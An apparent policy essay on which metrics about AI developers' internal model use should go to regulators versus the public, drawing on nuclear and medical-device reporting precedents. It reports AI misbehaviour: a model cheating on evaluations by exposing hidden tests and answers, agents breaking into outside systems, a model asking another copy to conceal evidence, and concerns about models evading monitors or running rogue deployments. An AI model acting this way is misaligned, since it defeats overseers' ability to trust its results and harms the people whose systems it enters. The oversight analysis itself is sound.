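They suggested confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with industry-wide totals, for four of these: subversion incidents, high-stakes decisions, the division of computing power and the capital share. This doesn't quite follow the ratings, because defects, researcher numbers and permission lists all rate higher than the capital share. Convenience may partly explain the choice, since companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes, whereas people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper.

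The rating for defects, like the one for subversion incidents, partly reflects embarrassment, since the figure could reveal poor oversight. The high rating for computing power is better justified, since rivals could use the figure to compare their resources and productivity with the company's.

In April, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed that each developer publish a summary of how it uses its models on sensitive internal work and give the details to regulators and auditors. It would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use changed significantly. They list fifteen example questions, and only about a third call for a number. They would start with four that they think are useful and carry little risk for the company:

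- which worrying behaviours it watches for, and how it would respond;
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones;
- what safeguards it has for internal models;
- what share of changes to the software that trains its best models a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the last of these four includes a risk indicator. The other three would produce descriptions, which readers can't easily compare from one quarter to the next.

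Charnock and colleagues also suggest delaying some information and publishing percentages instead of raw amounts of computing power. If published figures showed a company shifting a lot of computing power to internal use, rivals might hurry to do the same, so Charnock and colleagues would send such figures only to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Until the risks are clearer, they would let developers decide what to make public. Letting developers decide is the weakest part of the proposal, because a developer with a bad figure has the most reason to call it sensitive.

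In the third paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues ask policymakers to consider requiring standardised reports on AI research to governments and outside auditors, but they don't list the public among the recipients. Their co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

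Economists need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing for running AI systems. They use this breakdown to estimate the "returns to research effort", which indicate what would happen once AI did all the research. If the returns are above 1, each improvement would add enough AI labour to make the next one come faster, and if they are below 1, progress would fade. The central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but they rest on limited data. The spending breakdown is among the figures that companies guard most closely, and a government needs it to foresee an explosion in AI progress, though a hospital choosing a supplier does not.

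All three papers recommend giving the details to governments or auditors. They differ on what to tell the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend a regular public report, while the March paper proposes publishing at most industry-wide totals for its four confidential measures. The papers' agreement is not fully independent, since Alan Chan and Hilary Greaves worked on both the March and September papers and the April paper draws on the March one.

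These figures could go into California's quarterly internal-use summaries, so a regulator wouldn't need a new filing to collect them. Charnock and colleagues note that New York's law requires confidential summaries too.

### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Anthropic has published the share of its AI research that AI leads, which was 26% for August 2026. This seems like a figure a company would keep private, because rivals can use it to judge how well the company's automation is going. Mint reports that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, and that Anthropic plans to publish such measurements regularly.

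After that, it is hard to argue that the headline share is too valuable for any company to reveal. But a rival whose AI led only 5% of its research might not volunteer the figure. Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruitment and to leave out weak ones, and companies could treat this figure the same way. If a regulator wants it from every developer, it will probably have to require it.

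Anthropic was much more guarded about why its research had sped up. METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

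Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reason meets both the trade secret test and the racing test, at least for the methods behind the speed-up. But the public has to trust METR on the result, and METR admitted that it was asking for more trust than it would like.

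The published version did include news of training runs before the models' release, which Charnock and colleagues worry about. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and gives the months their training ended, between July and October. The codenames hide what the models are, but the dates show rivals how often Anthropic finishes training one. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, so it presumably thought the dates would do little harm.

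### Placing eleven indicators

To decide whether and in what form to publish an indicator, a regulator can start by identifying its main user and the least detailed figure that user could act on. It can then apply the five secrecy tests to that figure alone. The figure can go on the public page if nobody would plausibly misuse it. Otherwise, the regulator should remove only the details needed for misuse, such as the breakdown, the date or the company's name. It should also record what evidence would change the decision, so that companies can't reargue it every quarter.

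The table applies this to eleven indicators. An asterisk marks a choice on which reasonable people would differ.

| Indicator | Main user | Strongest reason for secrecy | Suggested form | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey on how much AI speeds up work | Independent experts | Almost none | Public, with the questions and number of replies | Teams so small that readers could identify people |
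| Share of AI research that AI leads* | Legislators | Racing | Public total; breakdown by type of work to the regulator | Evidence that a rival sped up because of the total |
| Capability-threshold status | Regulators and legislators | Racing | Public status, with the estimate and its range once the range reaches the threshold | A threshold on weapons, where an estimate might steer an attacker to the model |
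| Safeguard failure rate* | Customers | Help for attackers | Named rate 90 days after the quarter ends; types of attack to the regulator | Evidence that attackers can measure it easily despite account bans |
| Incident count (agents getting past their controls) | Regulators and journalists | Candour | Public count and rate, if they come from automatic logs | A count that depends on staff reporting their own mistakes |
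| AI subversion incidents* | Regulators and auditors | Help for attackers | Confidential now; named count after a year | A common definition, which would allow prompt publication |
| Security breaches* | Cybersecurity agencies | Help for attackers | Confidential now; named count after a year | Theft of model weights, or harm to outsiders, which the public should hear about at once |
| Division of computing power* | Regulators | Trade secrets | Public share for safety; full split confidential, then rounded after a year | Public estimates that already come close to the split |
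| Capital share of research spending | Economists and regulators | Trade secrets | Average over all developers | Company accounts that already reveal it |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Regulators and auditors | Trade secrets | Confidential; public rule on which decisions need a person's approval | An AI system making such a decision alone |
| Share of training-software changes that an expert reviews | Independent experts | Help for attackers | Public percentage; breakdown to the regulator | Reviews too hasty for the percentage to mean much |

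Staff surveys are the easiest indicators to publish and among the least informative. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had also based its February 2026 finding of low risk from automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and other problems. A regulator should publish survey results only next to a measured figure, or readers may mistake estimates like the 12-fold speed-up for measurements.

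An average suits the capital share because developers' figures are probably fairly similar. If five of them spent 70%, 65%, 60%, 60% and 55% of their research budgets on computing, the published average would be 62%. The company at 65% could work out that the other four averaged about 61%, but could infer little about any one of them.

For high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, Chan and colleagues would survey the people involved about what AI contributed. The answers would reveal a company's strategy, so the company should file them confidentially with the regulator. It can still publish its rules for these decisions. A rule such as "A person must approve every large training run" reveals no strategy to rivals, and publishing it lets journalists ask whether the company has ever broken it.

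#### A status close to the threshold

Publishing a status without a figure worked badly for Anthropic's threshold on automated research. Chan and colleagues describe the threshold as AI compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one, which is roughly a doubling of speed. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2".

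According to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it might plausibly have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

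In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, a remark thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's doubling doesn't settle the matter, because it compares the current pace with that of 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses an earlier baseline. But the disagreement is about a few hundredths of a point and the choice of baseline, so a reader told only that the figure is "below" the threshold can't judge who is right.

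The table therefore adds the estimate and its range when the range reaches the threshold. An estimate of 1.2 with a range of 1.1 to 1.4 could appear simply as "below", but an estimate of 1.97 would appear with its range. Rivals would learn little from this, since METR has already published a range for Anthropic.

#### The choices people would dispute

Publishing the total share of research led by AI is the better choice, because Anthropic's figure and METR's doubling are already public and a rival would gain little from another percentage. Someone who thinks the race between developers is very close would send the share only to the regulator.

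A customer's advocate would want a safeguard's failure rate published immediately, while a security officer would want to repair the weakness first. A 90-day wait is a compromise, and it has to apply to every developer and to good and bad results alike. If a developer could publish a result of 3 failures in 1,000 at once but hold back a result of 30, attackers would know that a missing figure meant a weak safeguard.

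The case for promptly publishing the number of subversion incidents is quite strong, since the total alone helps neither attackers nor rivals. But incidents are hard to define. A model that corrupts an experiment may be trying to undermine it or may have misunderstood an instruction, and two companies could classify the same event differently. A company that searches harder will also find more incidents, so the company with the laxest monitoring could report the fewest and be praised for it.

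Charnock and colleagues also mention the danger that misaligned models could use public details of safeguards to evade them. Models learn from public text, so a description of how one was caught might help a later one avoid the same monitor. This is a reason to withhold the description permanently, but it doesn't apply to the count. The one-year wait in the table is meant to give the regulator time to write a definition, and it should end early if the regulator finishes early.

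An outside group could also inform the public in the meantime. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the first such assessment, the Frontier Risk Report, concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Because this conclusion includes no count, rivals cannot work out each other's figures by subtraction, but readers cannot follow a trend either.

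People disagree about whether publishing only the number of security breaches at a company would help thieves. The number doesn't reveal how to break in, but a company with five breaches looks like an easier target than one with none. People who think serious attackers already know which companies are easier targets would publish the number immediately.

Of the figures on how a company divides its computing power, the share used for safety is the easiest for the public to use. Anthropic has published its own share, 6%, and the share for research carried out by AI, about 12%, so it evidently doesn't regard these as trade secrets. Some people would keep the rest of the breakdown confidential permanently, because even old figures show a company's strategy. Publishing rounded figures after a year would give up a little of that secrecy so that outside economists could check the government's estimates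 of how fast AI might improve itself.

### One developer's quarter

This example covers an invented developer, Tarn, for the three months ending June 30, 2027. Its regulator opens the file and updates the public page on July 30. The regulator has set Tarn's threshold for research speed-up at 2. The table shows what each reader sees for six indicators, and what the public sees a year later.

| Indicator | Regulator's file, July 2027 | Public page, July 2027 | Public page, July 2028 |
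|---|---|---|---|
| Research that AI leads | 38% (60% of coding, 20% of experiments, 10% of choosing what to study) | 38% | 38%, with the breakdown |
| Speed-up of research (threshold status) | 1.8, range 1.5 to 2.2, with scores for two unreleased models | Below the threshold; 1.8, range 1.5 to 2.2 | The same, with the scores for any model since released |
| Dangerous requests that got past the safeguard | 18 of 1,000, of which 11 used one technique; repair under way | Due on September 28 | 18 of 1,000; 6 of 1,000 after the repair |
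| Agents that got past their controls | 7 in 2 billion actions, with logs | 7, or 3.5 per billion actions | 7, with a short account of each |
| Security breaches | 2, with the route each intruder took | No theft of model weights | 2, both repaired |
| Research computing power | 7% on safety; training 48%, experiments 30%, running AI agents 22% | 7% on safety | 7% on safety; training 50%, experiments 30%, running AI agents 20% |

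The 38% is a weighted average. Coding makes up 50% of Tarn's research work, experiments 30% and choosing what to study 20%. The work AI leads in these areas makes up 30%, 6% and 2% of the total respectively, which adds up to 38%. Safety work is spread across training, experiments and running agents, so those three add up to 100% without a separate share for it.

A hospital looking at the page in July can compare Tarn's seven incidents with other developers' if the regulator has defined "incident" for all of them. It can't yet see that 18 dangerous requests got through, but it can see the previous quarter's rate, published on June 29. A rival learns that AI leads 38% of Tarn's research but not that coding accounts for most of it. An attacker doesn't learn about the technique that worked 11 times, and the regulator never publishes it.

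Readers of the public page can divide the count, 7, by the rate, 3.5 per billion actions, and learn that Tarn's agents took 2 billion actions, which shows how heavily the company uses them. This probably does little harm, since Anthropic disclosed its own figure of more than a billion agent decisions in a month. If Tarn could show that it was harmful, the regulator could publish the rate and leave out the count.

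The range for the speed-up is the most important entry in July, because it extends above 2 while the status is still "below". A legislator who sees it can ask what Tarn would do if the true figure were 2.2. If the page had shown only the status, that question would have had to wait until July 2028, and by then Tarn might have trained several more models.

The line on security is the hardest to defend. "No theft of model weights" is true and matters most to people outside the company, but many readers will take it to mean that nobody broke in. The regulator could avoid this by printing "breach count due in July 2028" next to it for every developer, whether or not it has had a breach. Someone who cares more about customers than about the risk of attracting thieves would publish the count of 2 in July 2027. They would have a good argument if the intruders had got into systems that held customers'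 data, and the regulator should then make an exception and tell those customers immediately.

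## Checking the figures and acting on confidential reports

Tarn reports on its public page that seven of its agents got past their controls. A hospital can compare that number with another developer's only if both companies counted the same things, and it can trust either number only if somebody has checked that nothing is missing. For figures that aren't published, the hospital has to rely on a regulator to read them and act.

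### One test, three answers

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. On its suite of software tasks, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. On another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score those runs.

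| Treatment of a cheating run | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None, because this is far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. If task length doubles every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle estimate has an upper limit of nearly six years of full-time work.

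METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI shared to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

METR's usual rule is the most sensible, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the task. It may still understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. A developer free to choose its own rule could report 11 hours to the regulator and 270 to its customers. A fixed scoring rule wouldn't fully solve the problem, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

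Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. This figure depends on judgement in a different way, because the company's own models did the rating, as it acknowledged at the time. Suppose they rated 260 of 1,000 tasks as led by Claude, and 80 of these were borderline cases in which a person stepped in several times. A stricter rater who moved half of the 80 down a level would report 22%. If a newer model does the rating next year, the share could change even if the work hasn't.

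Nobody has shown that Anthropic's ratings are wrong, and checking them would take little work. Outside raters could re-rate a random sample of 200 of the same tasks. The model should have rated about 52 of these as led by Claude. If the outside raters moved eight tasks down and none up, that would be good evidence that the model's ratings are too high. Anthropic could also have each new model re-rate an old batch of tasks before it rates any new ones.

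### Agreeing on what counts

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. The paper's working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses that could have. Tarn's seven escapes might all count under that definition and none under California's.

The NRC settled most of its definitions in NEI 99-02, a guideline it writes jointly with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body. The eighth revision has applied since January 1, 2025. If an operator and an inspector disagree about what the guideline means, they can look for the answer on a public list or, if it isn't there, submit a new question. NRC staff and industry representatives work through the questions at regular public meetings, and an approved answer applies to every plant until the next revision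 incorporates it. The NRC withholds questions that contain security details about a particular plant.

The term "unplanned scram" needs more explaining than it might seem to. NRC's *Archived FAQs*, which covers all the indicators, runs to 176 pages. In November 2003 a control rod dropped into the core of the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey during tests, and the operators then shut the reactor down by hand. The NRC's inspectors wanted to count this as an unplanned scram because the reactor had been critical (sustaining a chain reaction) or very close to it. The company replied that the indicator covers only critical reactors and that the chain reaction had already died away. The ruling was in the company's favor.

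At Oconee 3 in South Carolina, a software error during a start-up in December 2004 raised power from 3% to 6%, and the control system overcorrected until the reactor shut down. The shutdown didn't count as a scram either, because a scram has to be rapid and the control rods had moved at normal speed.

Operators at another plant planned to scram their reactor at 25% power on the way to a refuelling outage. At 28% they thought some equipment was about to fail, so they scrammed the reactor immediately. The fault turned out to be minor, but the scram counted because power had not yet fallen to the planned level.

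These rulings are useful because everyone can read them and the next plant gets the same answer, though they can look pedantic and the last one seems harsh. An AI regulator would soon face similar questions, such as whether an agent has got past its controls if it opens an unlocked file that it was instructed to leave alone.

A definition also has to deal with small numbers. NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) proposed a new version of the scram indicator, under which the agency would show no rate for reactors that had run for fewer than 2,400 hours in a year. At 2,300 hours, a single shutdown works out at 3.04 per 7,000 hours, enough to turn the plant's indicator white. An indicator for AI developers would need a similar minimum, or one escape could make a developer that has only just started using agents internally look like the worst company in the industry.

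Involving the industry in writing the rules brings in expertise, but it also gives operators a say in what the public can see. In April 2026 the trade body asked the NRC to drop the indicator for scrams with complications, in which other things also went wrong. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, points out that the main indicator already counts these scrams and that inspectors follow up every one. The NRC also never managed to link the indicator's threshold to the risk of core damage. Four of the eight questions operators have submitted since 2022 were about this indicator.

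Riti has a good case that the indicator overlaps with others and causes many arguments. Without it, though, someone who looked up a plant with two scrams would have to read the inspection reports to learn whether either had gone badly. AI developers will also want to drop the figures they argue about most, so a regulator that writes definitions with them should make the final decision.

### Checking the count

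Operators send their indicators to the NRC voluntarily, but federal rules require whatever they send to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Until recently, inspectors had a procedure for checking this. NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024) told them to compare the number of scrams a plant reported with the event reports it filed separately, and to check the plant's running hours. For the emergency drill indicator, they looked at a sample of attendance records. They checked all the data behind an indicator the first time, and samples after that.

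This worked because a false count would contradict records that a plant keeps for other reasons. Someone checking Tarn's count of seven escapes could look at the tickets its security team opened, or compare the 2 billion agent actions with its computing use.

The NRC also decided in advance how to handle bad data. Its *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026) defines an error as major if correcting it would push the indicator over a threshold, and as recurring if the operator repeatedly fails to fix errors over four quarters. If the operator and the agency can't resolve the problem, the NRC turns the indicator grey on its website and marks it with a "D" for discrepant. It can then collect the data itself or send extra inspectors. The grey mark is worth copying because it lets the public know that a figure is unreliable without accusing anybody of lying.

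The same document records that the NRC has retired the verification procedure. On March 25, 2026, the commissioners voted for changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Staff had argued in NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that plants had become much safer, based partly on a drop in bad findings and indicators. They used indicators as evidence because these "generally involve minimal subjectivity". That claim is surprising, since the system has 176 pages of settled arguments.

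Some checking of the figures may continue. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the NRC moved the most important parts of five eliminated procedures into others, and the grey-mark procedure still applies when an inspector happens to find an error. But the NRC used the good figures to justify fewer inspections and then dropped the routine check on them. It had 25 years of operating experience to support its decision, which no regulator of frontier AI has.

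### When counting shutdowns makes people slow to shut down

A reactor operator who sees something going wrong can scram the reactor (shut it down rapidly) by hand. That is usually the cautious choice, but it adds one to the plant's count of scrams. For a reactor that runs 7,000 hours in a year, the fourth scram turns the indicator white, and an operator who has already had three knows this.

An internal draft from April 2000 (NRC, 2000) warned that the indicator might discourage operators from scramming by hand, and industry representatives shared this worry. The incentive resembles the one that led surgeons in New York to avoid sicker patients. For six months, thirteen plants tested an NRC replacement that counted any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, with or without a scram.

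The replacement indicator didn't help. NRC (2002) reported that the old and new versions counted the same eight events during the trial. Staff also reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000 and found 13 that the new version would probably have missed. They concluded that an operator worried about the score would have just as much reason to hesitate under the new version, so they kept the old one.

Neither notice cites a case in which an operator delayed a scram to protect the plant's rating. The worry is plausible but unproven, so the NRC was right to keep its clear count rather than adopt one that would miss more scrams. The NRC could look for evidence by checking whether manual scrams become rarer at plants one short of the threshold.

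The equivalent mistake in AI would be to count how often staff cut off an agent or stop a training run. An engineer who suspects trouble should feel free to stop a run even if it may turn out to have been fine. A regulator could instead count what the agents did and leave out how staff responded, or collect the number of emergency stops without setting a threshold.

### Device reports that doctors couldn't see

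A confidential filing can be accurate and still do little good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and it puts most reports in a public database. In the late 1990s it began letting some companies send periodic summaries of problems it already understood well. This spared reviewers thousands of near-identical reports, which was a reasonable aim, but the summaries went into an internal database that the public couldn't search.

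Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News exposed the arrangement in March 2019, in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices*. She found that it had covered about 100 kinds of device and that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. Her main example was the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue inside the body. For 2016, the public database showed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

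One surgeon told Jewett that after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, he searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even a former FDA commissioner told her he had known nothing about the programme.

The FDA wrote to doctors about staplers the day after the article appeared, and in April it proposed stricter rules for them. By the end of May it had added up all the stapler reports since 2011, and the total was 109,997:

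- 412 deaths;
- 11,181 serious injuries;
- 98,404 malfunctions.

In June it ended the programme and released the old summaries, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999.

The totals don't show how dangerous staplers are, because nobody counted how often surgeons used them, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. A hospital could still have used the totals to question its supplier or train its surgeons. The FDA had the information for years, but the pressure to act came within weeks of publication. Manufacturers had filed their reports as the agency told them to, and the failure came afterwards.

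California's internal-use summaries resemble the FDA's device summaries quite closely, since they too are periodic, condensed and closed to the public.

### What happened to the reports in 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified the EU. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had already examined the statutory definition and concluded that the state laws arguably didn't apply. Because nobody was killed or hurt, the only category that could apply is the one for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

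Each part of that category was hard to apply. The agents may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to solve the task, and the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they did. The law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI had apparently not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exclusion probably didn't apply. The hardest part was showing that a breach with limited costs and no injuries had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company would have to investigate all this before it knew whether to report, even though the report is meant to start the investigation.

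Federal rules didn't fill the gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, harms consumers, affects investors or falls under an industry-specific rule. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

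Notifying the EU achieved more, since officials there had a report, but GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. The public found out because Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Similarly, GovAI finds that other recent cases came to light through independent researchers, government testers, and voluntary disclosures by AI companies and the businesses their agents had broken into.

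In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents gained access to an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. California, New York and the EU set legal deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, but only better monitoring could have shortened the delay from June to August, because OpenAI couldn't report an incident it hadn't noticed.

The wait from August to September is easier to blame on the company. A prompt filing in California still wouldn't have helped the Australians, since the state's emergency office may forward reports to American officials but has no provision for sending them to foreign governments. A better rule would make the developer tell whoever owns the system its agent entered, separately from any report to a regulator. All 50 states already have a similar rule requiring companies to notify people whose personal information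 has leaked.

### Duties on the regulator

A company that files confidentially gives the regulator information in return for secrecy. The public can't see the filing, so it needs some assurance that the regulator is doing its job.

#### Staff and deadlines

The regulator needs people who can tell a serious incident from a trivial one. Kolt and colleagues propose that government fund this expertise specifically. Hiring these people is hard because AI companies pay far more than government, and those who come from a developer may be too sympathetic to it. The NRC expects its resident inspectors to spend at least a week each year inspecting a different plant, so that they don't get too used to one operator. An AI regulator could rotate its staff too, but with only five to eight large developers it would soon run out of new places to send them.

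The NRC also publishes grades for its own work. For 2022 it gave itself a red grade because 18 of its 328 inspectors, examiners and risk analysts had missed required training, mostly because of a pandemic backlog. It also gave itself a yellow because it had filled only 93.3% of its resident inspector posts, according to its *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*. An AI regulator could publish the same kind of information without revealing anything about a developer.

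AI laws set deadlines for companies but far fewer for officials. California's emergency office has to review developers' incident reports, for example, but the Act sets no deadline for this. A law could give the regulator two working days to confirm that it has received a report and 30 days to decide whether to ask questions, send inspectors or close the file. The regulator could then publish how often it met each deadline.

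The objection is that staff under time pressure may close files too early. It would help to let companies send a short notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the problem, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

Officials can also excuse their own failures. The NRC was due to post plants' indicators for the third quarter of 2022 on November 4, but a technical fault delayed the postings for all 93 reactors by one business day. Under the NRC's rules, more than three late postings earn a red grade, but staff marked the grade "not evaluated" because a single fault had caused all the delays. That was fair, and anyone can judge the excuse because the NRC published it.

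#### Sharing between agencies

Arnold and Llerena think it makes little sense that some state laws restrict sharing of the internal-use assessments, since these are among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, which is mostly a federal matter. A state office might receive the first sign that a model is deceiving its developer and have nobody to ask whether other companies have seen the same thing. The EU's AI Act allows officials to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed suitable agreements. Under such an agreement, Canberra could have learned about the portal sooner if OpenAI had filed a report in Europe.

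Each extra recipient could also leak the report, and sharing it can change which secrecy rules apply. A report that California's law protects becomes subject to federal records law once it reaches a federal agency. A company may reasonably want to know in advance who will see its filing. A regulator could share the type of attack and the affected software widely, but give the developer's name and methods only to the agencies that need them.

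#### Using a report against the company that filed it

GovAI recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences. Kolt and colleagues propose something similar, and the FAA already offers pilots this kind of protection.

If the protection is too broad, a company could report an incident mainly to shield itself from lawsuits, and the people it harmed would lose a way to get compensation. A sensible compromise would stop the regulator from fining a company merely for what it reported on time and in full, while still letting courts obtain the underlying logs. The protection should end if the company hid something. Kolt and colleagues would also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting, which gives companies a reason to keep proper records before anything goes wrong.

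Safe harbours don't stop a company from testing less so that it has less to report. To address this, Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments.

#### Telling the public in an emergency

A regulator that receives evidence of a continuing danger should be able to warn people, even if the evidence came in a confidential report. Arnold and Llerena would give governments this power, partly because a flaw in widely used software can affect companies that have no connection with the developer. They add that some of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from outside experts, academics and rival companies' employees, who could ask them only because the basic facts were public.

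Officials could do harm by publishing too soon. A warning that describes an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Companies might also write vaguer reports if they thought any of them could end up in the news. A narrow test would help. The regulator could publish only if the danger is continuing and people could protect themselves by knowing about it, and it should leave out whatever an attacker could use. A stapler warning in 2016 would easily have passed this test. The law should also require officials to record their reasons when they decide not to publish, so that a legislator or an inspector general can check them later.

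#### Independent audits

The public value of an auditor's recount depends on who controls the auditor. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. Both sides informally understood that the review was only to check for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

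METR deserves credit for that candour, but the public shouldn't have to rely on it. A law could let the regulator choose the auditor, charge the developer for the work, and limit the company's review to marking trade secrets and security details. The company would then have less reason to be open with the auditor than with an organization it had invited in, so the auditor would need a legal right to see records. But METR values the current informal arrangement because it allows experiments without the friction of formal oversight, and developers might share less if every outside reviewer were an inspector.

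Checking the figures also requires that the records exist, so GovAI wants rules on what data developers must preserve. It also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. Such ways of identifying agents would have helped Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it but had to wait for OpenAI to say whose it was. GovAI also wants developers to write a plan for fixing each failure, and regulators to check that they carried it out.

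Checking the count of recorded incidents won't be enough if models learn to hide their misbehavior. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared cases of Sol misbehaving, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. It would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer such problems, because the model might have learned to evade the monitors. An auditor who saw Tarn's count fall from seven to one would therefore have to test the monitor itself, for example by planting escapes for it to find. METR thinks nobody can settle the question by testing a model before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.
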